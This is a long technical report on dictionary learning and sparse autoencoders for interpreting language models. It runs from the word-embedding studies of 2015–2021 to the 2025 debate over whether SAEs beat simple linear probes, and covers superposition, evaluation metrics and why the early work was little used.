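# Sparse dictionary learning in language models, from word embeddings to the 2025 turn away from sparse autoencoders

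## What are dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that express each vector in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set called the dictionary. The methods learn the dictionary from the same data. In work on language models, the vectors are the model's internal states, and researchers hope that each dictionary element stands for one concept a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns both a dictionary and a quick way to compute the weights for new vectors.

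Researchers tried dictionary learning on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) in the 2010s, but few others took it up. It returned in 2023 in the form of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By January 2025, SAEs were the most popular way of breaking a network into parts without labelled examples, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how neural networks compute their outputs. Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done worse than much simpler methods on a practical task, and shifted its research away from them. Judging that decision requires knowing what an SAE computes and how its users measure success.

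### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and recomputes that vector layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation between layers has 2,304 entries. In some parts of a network, each entry passes separately through a nonlinear function, and researchers call those entries neurons.

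Studying what makes each neuron fire is mostly not enough to interpret a language model's activations, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several unrelated kinds of input. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

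A concept might instead correspond to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many entries. Word embeddings gave an early example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. A property that the model itself represents is called a feature. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions and that the distance along a direction gives the strength of the feature.

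Representing features as directions may also explain why neurons are polysemantic. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. This overlap causes what researchers call interference: when one feature is active, others that share part of its direction look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

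Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

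That shows superposition can arise in training, but not that large language models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that language models use superposition either, since they can appear without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes two meanings. Sharkey and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or just useful.

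### The dictionary-learning problem

Suppose the hypothesis is right. Finding the features then means finding a matrix D such that, for every activation x,

x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Each column of D is a direction, and each entry of z gives the amount of that direction in x. D has more columns than x has entries, so there are more unknowns than equations, and in general infinitely many vectors z reproduce x exactly. To narrow the choice, the algorithm looks for a sparse z, which uses only a few columns of D. It learns both D and z without labels.

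In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They wrote small image patches as weighted sums of learned patterns, and minimised the squared error of the sum plus a penalty for spreading the activity over many coefficients. The algorithm solved for the coefficients of each patch and adjusted the patterns after every hundred patches. After some 400,000 presentations of patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest, most of the 192 patterns had become short oriented edges at various scales, similar to the stimuli the cells respond to most. The algorithm also recovered the known components of artificial images. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field examined the case relevant to this report,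 in which there are more patterns than input dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites that work and treats recovering features from superposition as the same mathematical problem.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

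z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, b_e and b_d are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_d is its direction, so W_d corresponds to D. The SAE learns latents, which may or may not match the features of the model itself. SAEs vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

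Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents, none of which is negative, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually also fix the length of each column of W_d at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the latents any sparser.

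The penalty makes the latents too small, because it depends on their size as well as on whether they are active. Newer designs avoid this. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead*. It sets values below a learned threshold to zero, leaves those above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values.

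### An example by hand

Three colours in two dimensions, an illustration in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), make a case small enough to compute on paper. Let the dictionary hold three directions 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the biases are zero and the encoder is the transpose of the dictionary, each latent is the dot product of x with that latent's dictionary direction, or zero if that product is negative.

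The input x = (−1, 1.74) is green at strength 2. The red product is −1 and the blue product is 0.5 − 1.51, or about −1, so both of those latents are 0. The green product is (−1)(−0.5) + (1.74)(0.87), so the green latent is about 2.01. Only the green latent is active, and the decoder returns x almost exactly.

Adding red and green at strength 1 each gives x = (0.5, 0.87). The red product is 0.5. The green product is −0.25 + 0.76, also about 0.5, and the blue product is negative again. The correct two latents are active, but each has a value of 0.5 instead of the true strength of 1, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.44), half of x. This error is called interference, and it occurs because the red and green directions point partly against each other (their dot product is −0.5), so each lowers the other's value by 0.5.

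Doubling the encoder's weights would fix the sum of red and green, but for green alone it would make the latent 4 instead of the correct 2.

Olshausen and Field's approach avoids this problem because it solves for z afresh on every input. For the sum of red and green, a solver that computes the smallest z reproducing x returns exactly 1, 1 and 0. With the penalty from the SAE loss and λ = 0.1, it returns 0.9, 0.9 and 0, an example of the shrinkage that TopK and JumpReLU avoid.

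An SAE replaces the solver with one fixed calculation, a matrix multiplication followed by ReLU. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the difficulty in the colour example is general. When two or more features can be active together in a space with fewer dimensions than features, no encoder of this form recovers every sparse z correctly, even when a solver could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

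Bricken and colleagues tried several classic solvers and chose the SAE because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger solver might find features in the activations that the model itself could not use, since its layers are little more than matrix multiplications and ReLUs. But the learned encoder makes it harder to tell whether a poor result comes from the encoder or the dictionary. For that reason, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind experimented with discarding a trained encoder, keeping the decoder and solving for the latents directly, which tests the dictionary separately.

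### Probes, steering and downstream tasks

A downstream task is one that people can define and score without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging prompts that mention a particular person. The linear probe is the standard tool for detecting a chosen concept. A researcher collects activations from examples with and without the concept, labels them, and fits one weight per entry of the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A probe doesn't need a dictionary, but it does need labels, which SAE training doesn't.

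A sparse SAE probe is a classifier that uses only a few latents as inputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran each activation through an SAE, picked the k latents whose average values differed most between the two groups, and fitted a classifier on those alone, mostly with k at 16 or 128. If latents are concepts, a few of them should be enough, and a classifier with so few inputs is less able to fit noise. The natural baseline is the linear probe, a simpler method to compare with the SAE probe on the same task.

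Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off. A probe can learn patterns that hold only in its training set, so researchers test it out of distribution, on examples from a different source. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, changed the language of some test sets and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others.

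Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction can come from an SAE latent or simply from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of text. Bricken and colleagues used a version of steering to check that a latent for Arabic script affects the output as its label suggests. They held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10.

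### Internal scores, and why they do not settle the matter

Most work on SAEs has relied on scores that are easier to compute and need no outside task. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Papers often report it as explained variance, where 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no better than always outputting the average activation. Researchers also measure the error by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and checking how much worse the model's predictions become. How serious the damage looks depends heavily on the scale used. On a common scale that compares it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether, the 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. On another scale, GPT-4 with the same SAE's reconstructions predicted text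 about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

An SAE can score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction and still reveal nothing about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent, with an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed the same problem at realistic sizes in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one of them matched 3 out of 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text,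 all four explained about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well whether or not it finds the true directions. In a real language model the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't check an SAE against them.

An auto-interpretability score measures how well a description of a latent's meaning predicts where the latent fires on other text. A language model writes the description after reading passages where the latent fires. Vague descriptions can score too high. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" earned a high score, although it also covers many cases where the unit does not fire.

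A more basic worry is that a latent can be easy to describe yet unrelated to what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, in many settings get auto-interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted the SAE, fixing some of its parts at random values or holding them near their starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. However, the mildest restriction still lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning, so the similar scores are weaker evidence than they first appear.

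Scores that use labelled concepts better distinguish a trained model from a random one. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, the SAEs from a trained model clearly beat those from a random model at sparse probing, but only slightly at auto-interpretability. However, sparse probing barely separated the crippled SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues from the ordinary ones (0.69 against 0.72). This score most likely depends mainly on what information the activations contain, and much less on whether the SAE has separated it into the model's own features.

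## What did dictionary learning find in word embeddings?

The best-known word embeddings of the 2010s, word2vec and GloVe, commonly give each word a vector of 300 numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in billions of words of text. Individual entries of these vectors are as hard to interpret as polysemantic neurons. For example, one GloVe entry is large for "mathematics" but largest for words such as "robes", "aviation" and "dioceses". Between 2015 and 2021, several groups used dictionary learning to look for directions with clearer meanings, first in word embeddings and then in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

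### Longer, sparser vectors and the word-intrusion test

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) took four existing sets of embeddings and replaced each vector with a much longer one made mostly of zeros. They learned each dictionary with a penalty on the absolute values in z and a small penalty on the size of the entries in D. For the 300-entry GloVe and word2vec vectors, each dictionary had 3,000 columns, and 91–92% of the entries in the new vectors were zero. The other two sets had vectors of about 50 entries, with dictionaries of 500 and 960 columns.

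In the GloVe version, an average word still has about 270 nonzero entries (9% of 3,000), almost as many as the original vector had, so the high percentage of zeros can be misleading. The entries could also be negative. A second version allowed only non-negative values and then changed every positive value to 1, so each word became a list of properties that it either has or lacks.

Faruqui and colleagues used the word-intrusion test, which came from research on topic models, to find out whether people could interpret the new dimensions. A judge sees five words in random order. Four of them have the highest values on one dimension. The fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top tenth of another. If the dimension has a clear meaning, judges should identify the intruder more often than the 20% expected from guessing. In one question, the words were "naval",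 "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the intruder was "identity".

Three judges correctly answered an average of 57% of the questions on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, with 100 questions for each. The questions covered only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, so they don't show how readable a typical dimension is. Even among the five highest-variance dimensions of one sparse set, one had "stadium", "belt", "championship", "toll", "ride" and "coach" as its top words.

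The sparse vectors also did better as inputs to other programs. Across seven tasks, including sentiment analysis and sorting questions by type, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain this, because the average fell below 70 when Faruqui and colleagues made the vectors sparse or binary without making them longer. Some of the gain may come from the longer vectors giving the classifier ten to twenty times as many inputs.

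### The senses of an ambiguous word

A word such as "tie" has only one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had. This gives a reason to expect dictionary learning to work on word embeddings. Faruqui and colleagues had already shown that it did, but only by experiment.

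The argument starts from a simplified model of how text arises. At each point in a text, a vector c represents what the text is about, and a word w with vector v_w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). Words whose vectors point in a similar direction to c are therefore more likely. Arora and colleagues assume that c has a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ and that a single c produces a whole window of n words. Bayes' rule then gives two estimates of c:

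- knowing only that w appears: (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w
- knowing all n words in the window: (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v₁ + … + v_n)

Averaging the second estimate over all windows that contain w must give the first. Rearranging yields

v_w ≈ A × (the average word vector in windows around w),

where the matrix A is the same for every word.

Now suppose someone goes through the corpus and replaces each "tie" with tie₁ when it means clothing and tie₂ when it means a drawn match. The windows around "tie" are just the windows around tie₁ and tie₂ pooled together, so their average is a weighted average of the two groups. Multiplying by A preserves the weights. If the senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, then

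v_tie ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_tie₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_tie₂.

If three quarters of the uses meant clothing, for instance, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

Real text does not follow this model exactly, so Arora and colleagues tested the prediction with invented ambiguous words. They paired unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new token throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for that token. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors for the new tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums (1 means the same direction). With 30,000 pairs, covering about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. They also used definitions and example sentences from the dictionary database WordNet to estimate a vector for each sense of real ambiguous words. The word vectors lay fairly close to the space spanned by their sense vectors, with average cosines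 of 0.72 to 0.76.

Arora and colleagues decomposed all the word vectors together to find the directions that add up to each one. The clothing sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket", so a small dictionary for the whole vocabulary will probably include that direction. They used k-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between choosing a few dictionary elements for each word and improving the elements, on 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The dictionary had about 2,000 elements, which they called atoms of discourse, and each word could use at most five.

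For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms were:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first atom matches the clothing sense, and the next two both concern sport. The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two of a word's atoms are often wrong. Allowing more than five atoms per word would add more of these errors, because a word's vector has a fixed length. As more atoms are added, some of their weights become too small to tell apart from noise. For "spring", the atoms cover the start of a period, car suspension, flowers, creeks and weather.

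Arora and colleagues also devised a test they called a police lineup. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses between them and described each sense with eight related words. The program received one ambiguous word and 20 senses, and had to pick out the senses that belonged to that word. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers performed similarly. The program used the full word vector as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to give every sense in WordNet its own. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the atoms alone separate senses.

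### A sparse autoencoder in 2017

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) replaced the solver with a neural network that has the same parts as the SAEs of 2023. The network had 1,000 latents and took 300-entry GloVe or word2vec vectors as input. They trained it on 15,000 common words, adding random noise to the vectors.

The main difference from later SAEs is the sparsity penalty, which has two parts. Each latent takes a value z between 0 and 1, and the first part penalizes a latent if its average value over all words exceeds 0.15. A latent could avoid this penalty without being sparse by taking the value 0.15 on every word, so the second part adds z(1 − z), which is largest at z = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. This pushes latents to be either fully on or fully off. If every latent were fully on or off, a word would have at most about 150 active latents on average. Subramanian and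 colleagues also tried the sum-of-values penalty that became standard in 2023, but it gave less coherent groups of words at the same reconstruction error.

They ran the word-intrusion test on 300 dimensions from each set of vectors. Three paid online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the percentage of intruders found.

| Starting vectors | Original dimensions | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
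|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The original dimensions scored barely above guessing. Faruqui and colleagues' method did much worse than in their own test, perhaps because Subramanian and colleagues sampled its dimensions at random instead of taking those with the highest variance. They also gave it 1,000 dimensions instead of 3,000, and tuned SPINE using an automatic measure of how well the top words fit together, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity. The comparison therefore favours SPINE, although the gap is probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

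A high intrusion score shows that a direction points towards a group of related words, which many directions do. It doesn't show that the embedding is a sum of such directions. For example, if the direction were just the vector for "trousers", the highest-scoring words would be other clothes, and judges would easily spot an intruder. Subramanian and colleagues themselves point out that neighbouring words in GloVe and word2vec already form coherent groups.

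SPINE's vectors beat the original embeddings on six of seven practical tasks when they were made from GloVe, but on only three when they were made from word2vec. With 2,000 or more latents, the dimensions became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks dropped severely. At the extreme, a dictionary with one latent per word would be perfectly interpretable but would not capture how words relate to each other. Gao and colleagues later described the same problem for infinitely wide SAEs.

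*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) built interpretable embeddings with a method based on topic models, rather than by decomposing existing vectors. Each dimension stands for a fine-grained sense, and its value gives the relevance of that sense to the word. Panigrahi and colleagues reported results competitive with the best methods on tasks such as word similarity and sense induction. *Word Equations* (2020) used sparse coding, but with a predefined dictionary of ordinary words and grammatical labels. It represents "carbon" as 0.79 times "nitrogen", minus 0.38 times a label for capitalisation, plus 0.3 times "fossil" and 17 smaller terms. This removes the need to guess what an element means, but the explanation can only use concepts the researchers put in the dictionary. Some terms are also hard to interpret, such as the small negative amounts of "demon" and "witches"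 in the equation for "reefs".

### Analogies as sums of factors

Word embeddings became famous for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, used a dictionary to show what such a calculation adds and removes. Co-author Bruno Olshausen's earlier work on the visual cortex had introduced the method. The team learned 1,000 directions, which they called word factors, from 300-entry vectors, using a sparsity penalty and allowing only non-negative weights. They named the factors by hand after looking at the common words with the largest weights. Some factors represented topics such as medicine, fruit and countries, and others represented grammatical properties such as the superlative. They could not identify a meaning for somewhat less than 10% of the factors.

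In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, the words in the king–queen analogy decompose roughly as follows, where a and b stand for positive weights:

king ≈ a₁ · royal + a₂ · bedding + other factors

queen ≈ b₁ · royal + b₂ · bedding + b₃ · female + other factors

The bedding factor appears because web pages often mention king-size and queen-size beds. If "king" and "queen" have similar amounts of their shared factors, they differ mainly in the female factor. That factor is also active for "woman" and has zero weight for the male words that Zhang and colleagues checked. Subtracting "man" from "woman" should therefore leave mostly the female factor, and adding the result to "king" gives a vector close to "queen".

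Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding factors to word vectors and subtracting them. Each factor had length 1 and the word vectors had an average length of 7.2, so they first multiplied the factor by 4. "King" plus the female factor landed nearest to "queen", "hospital" plus the vehicle factor nearest to "ambulance", and "kindle" minus the book factor nearest to "ipad". One of their examples looks wrong, because adding the factor for negative prefixes to "unwise" gave "prudent", which one would expect from subtracting it.

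Zhang and colleagues then used the factors to correct analogies that ordinary vector arithmetic gets wrong. For instance, worse − bad + cheap gives "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". They grouped factors that tend to be active on the same words, and required the answer to be strong on the group that matched the relation. In the king–queen example, the answer had to score higher on the female group than the male words did. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies rose from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe and by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points for three other embeddings. This suggests that the factors capture the relations, but the comparison is uneven because only the corrected method gets information about which relation each question tests.

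The dictionary also revealed differences between embeddings that Zhang and colleagues had not set out to find. In a GloVe model trained only on Wikipedia, "king" lacked the bedding factor. They checked the Wikipedia text and found that "king" occurred over 30 times more often with words from the royal factor than with words from the bedding factor. In fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words, "sing" had an unusually large weight on a factor for verb forms ending in "-ing", apparently because it ends in those letters.

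### From word vectors to a transformer

Zhang and colleagues noted a limit of this work: the vectors they studied ignore the sentence a word appears in. In a transformer, "left" has different activations in "she left" and "the left hand". Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the same non-negative sparse coding to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768-entry activations. Chen and Olshausen worked on both papers.

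Yun and colleagues saw dictionary learning as an alternative to probes, which they argued can only confirm that a model represents something researchers already thought to look for. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a direction from an early layer can persist into later ones. They therefore trained one dictionary on activations from all layers together. They called each dictionary element a transformer factor. For each factor, they collected the 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer and looked at the passages these came from. They plotted the average of those coefficients by layer to show where in the network the factor became strong.

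Factors that peaked early mostly separated the meanings of single words. For one factor that responded to "left", the passages with the largest coefficients in BERT's input layer used the word in several senses, but by layer 4 they all used it to mean "departed". To check this beyond the top passages, Yun and colleagues took every sentence containing "left" from the Brown corpus, in which people had labeled each word's part of speech. A classifier that used only the factor's layer 4 coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained further to label parts of speech.

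This was in effect a sparse probe with a single input, two years before the revival of SAEs. The dictionary had separated the verb without labels, although fitting the classifier required them. The comparison omits a linear probe trained on the same layer-4 activations, the baseline that became central in 2025. That probe could use all 768 entries, so it might have done as well or better. The test also covers only one word, chosen because its factor looked clear.

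Other factors responded to patterns across a phrase or sentence. For ten of them, Yun and colleagues read the 200 passages with the largest coefficients in each of four layers and counted how many fitted a description of the factor's pattern. One factor responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its top passages in layers 4 and 6 fitted that description, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. For a factor that responded to organisations followed by their abbreviations, the share was only 63% by layer 10.

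Yun and colleagues also wrote sentences to test a factor they had labelled "consecutive adjectives". Its coefficient was 9.5 on the original sentence, which described an album with a string of enthusiastic adjectives. Replacing these with other positive adjectives gave 9.2, replacing them with negative ones gave 8.2, and an unrelated sentence gave 0. They took this as confirmation of the label, but two of their other results fit it less well. Neutral adjectives such as "smooth" and "electronic" lowered the coefficient to 6.2, while deleting three of the adjectives lowered it only to 7.8. If the factor detected only strings of adjectives, deleting some should have had a larger effect than making them neutral, so it may respond partly to the language of reviews.

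The last group of factors responded to patterns across longer stretches of text. One responded to repeated passages, whatever they said, and another to the opening of a biography. Yun and colleagues used a technique called LIME to find out which words mattered. They replaced random words with an unknown-word marker, recorded how the factor's coefficient changed, and fitted a linear model to the results. For the biography factor, the date of birth, name, family relations and career all contributed.

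All of these are selected examples. Yun and colleagues acknowledged the risk of cherry-picking and put up a website where readers could browse other factors. They did not report what share of the factors had a clear meaning.

### Stability, causation and scale

By 2021, dictionary learning had found readable directions in several kinds of word embeddings and in one transformer, and had separated word senses without labels. It was less clear whether a second run would find the same directions. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, complained that sparse methods for word embeddings "tend to yield different results each time". They attributed this to how these methods choose among groups of related dictionary elements. If two elements point in nearly the same direction, either can represent a word almost equally well, so small differences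 in training can determine which one the method uses.

However, there is some evidence that some directions are stable. Arora and colleagues ran their algorithm several times from different random starting points and found that a large fraction of the atoms in one run had a close match in another. When they merged two dictionaries and removed duplicates, the result was about the same size as each one alone. But they used these comparisons to choose the dictionary size, so the agreement may not hold for larger dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues found that different embeddings gave qualitatively similar factors, but they did not report how many matched.

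None of these experiments showed that a model uses the directions. Adding the female factor to "king" and looking up the nearest word does not involve running a model. Yun and colleagues ran BERT, but they changed only its input text and observed how the factors responded. To show that a factor had a causal role, they would have had to add or remove it inside BERT and measure the effect on the predictions. Bricken and colleagues later ran this kind of test on their latent for Arabic script.

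The experiments were also small. Zhang and colleagues trained their 1,000 factors in two to three hours on a single consumer graphics card. A fixed embedding has only one vector per word, so SPINE could learn from 15,000 examples, whereas a language model produces a new activation for every token it processes. Zhang and colleagues' solver took up to 500 steps for each batch of 100 words, and Yun and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps for each batch of 200 activations. Repeating that for billions of activations would have taken a great deal of computation. SPINE's one-step encoder could have avoided those repeated steps, but it had been tried only on word embeddings.

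## Why was the early work little used, and what brought it back?

Work on dictionaries for language vectors never quite stopped after 2015, but few people joined it. Some of the researchers who extended it from word embeddings to a transformer in 2021 had already worked on the embeddings. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the communities that study the insides of language models, describes sparse encoding as a long-standing interest of natural language processing (NLP). It cites seven works from 2018 to 2023 as examples, some of which concern other kinds of sparsity, and eleven examples of follow-up to Bricken and colleagues' October 2023 paper, all from 2024. Neither list is a full count of the literature, but the difference in pace is large.

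The early papers were little used, but the people who revived the method knew about them. Bricken and colleagues cite six of them, from Faruqui's in 2015 to Yun's in 2021, and present their work as part of that tradition. Kantamneni and colleagues begin their history of the method with Arora and Yun.

Other accounts start the history later. The interpretability researcher agarriga writes that two teams "invented" SAEs in 2023, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often begin their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, so a student could easily learn the method without hearing about its earlier history.

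Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) date from before 2023. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts (2026) traces them to course notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011 and a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, whose method already kept only the k largest values, as TopK SAEs do. As far as Potts knows, SPINE in 2017 was the first to apply an SAE to learned vectors of language. Potts is not neutral, since his text is a commentary on a comic song he wrote about the field, and he helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods. However, these dates don't depend on his opinion of SAEs.

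### Did safety researchers reinvent older work?

Most of the people behind the revival took up interpretability because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Stephen Casper (2023) accused this community of reinventing or renaming existing work, with polysemanticity and superposition among his main examples. Machine learning researchers had studied the mixing of concepts across neurons since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". In 2016, before safety researchers used either term for neural networks, Arora and colleagues had called words "polysemous" and their vectors a "superposition" of senses. Casper thought the new vocabulary had kept two groups working on the same problem from learning from each other.

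One reader objected that restating old ideas in a new form is valuable in itself, and another found "reinventing" far too strong a word for some of Casper's other examples. Bricken and colleagues later gave a more technical reason to distinguish superposition from entanglement. Researchers studying entanglement usually look for as many factors as the space has dimensions, whereas under the superposition hypothesis there are more. If there are more, a network that kept one concept per dimension would have to discard many concepts.

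That separates superposition from most of the entanglement literature, but not from the work of Arora and colleagues, whose dictionary also had more elements than dimensions. But their explanation was different, and it makes sense only if each word has one fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues' explanation, that sparse features interfere little, could hold for any network. Casper's charge is therefore strong for the method and the vocabulary, but weaker for the theory.

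Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the two groups came to overlook each other's work. Many of the newcomers had trained outside NLP, and some outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development. Many NLP researchers didn't know the newcomers' work existed. When it began to reach academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it ignored their own. Jacob Andreas, for example, joked in 2023 that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing".

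Because of this separation, the newcomers may have missed some useful warnings. For example, Subramanian and colleagues had already had trouble with very wide dictionaries and with the sparsity penalty that became standard in 2023.

### Possible reasons for the low uptake

The best-documented reason the early work was little used is the decline of static word embeddings. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that enthusiasm for analysing them "proved transient". By 2016 critics had pointed out that some interesting properties of the vectors did not correlate with how well programs using them performed. A 2017 analysis found that the geometry of the vectors depended heavily on word frequency, not just meaning. Transformers then took over the rankings on standard language tasks, and researchers wanted to understand them instead.

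Dictionary learning plausibly lost its audience for the same reason, since almost all of the early work used fixed vectors. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Yun and colleagues had a working method for BERT in 2021, and the approach didn't spread until a different community took it up.

In the years after 2016, NLP researchers also used other tools, such as attention maps (which show how much the model draws on each earlier word), analysis of single neurons, and probes. They typically asked questions like whether some layer of a network encodes grammar. Linguists had already labelled large amounts of text for grammar, so researchers could test this directly with a probe. A method that finds unnamed directions is more useful to people who don't know what to look for, and few NLP researchers seem to have been in that position. This too is an inference from what they published.

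Judging sparse vectors by their benchmark scores may have worked against them. In their abstract, Faruqui and colleagues say their most important result is that their vectors beat the originals on benchmark tasks. That was a good reason to use sparse vectors in 2015, but transformers later did much better on similar tasks. The remaining argument for sparse vectors was the claim that people could interpret their dimensions. The timing fits this explanation for why researchers dropped the method, but no source confirms it.

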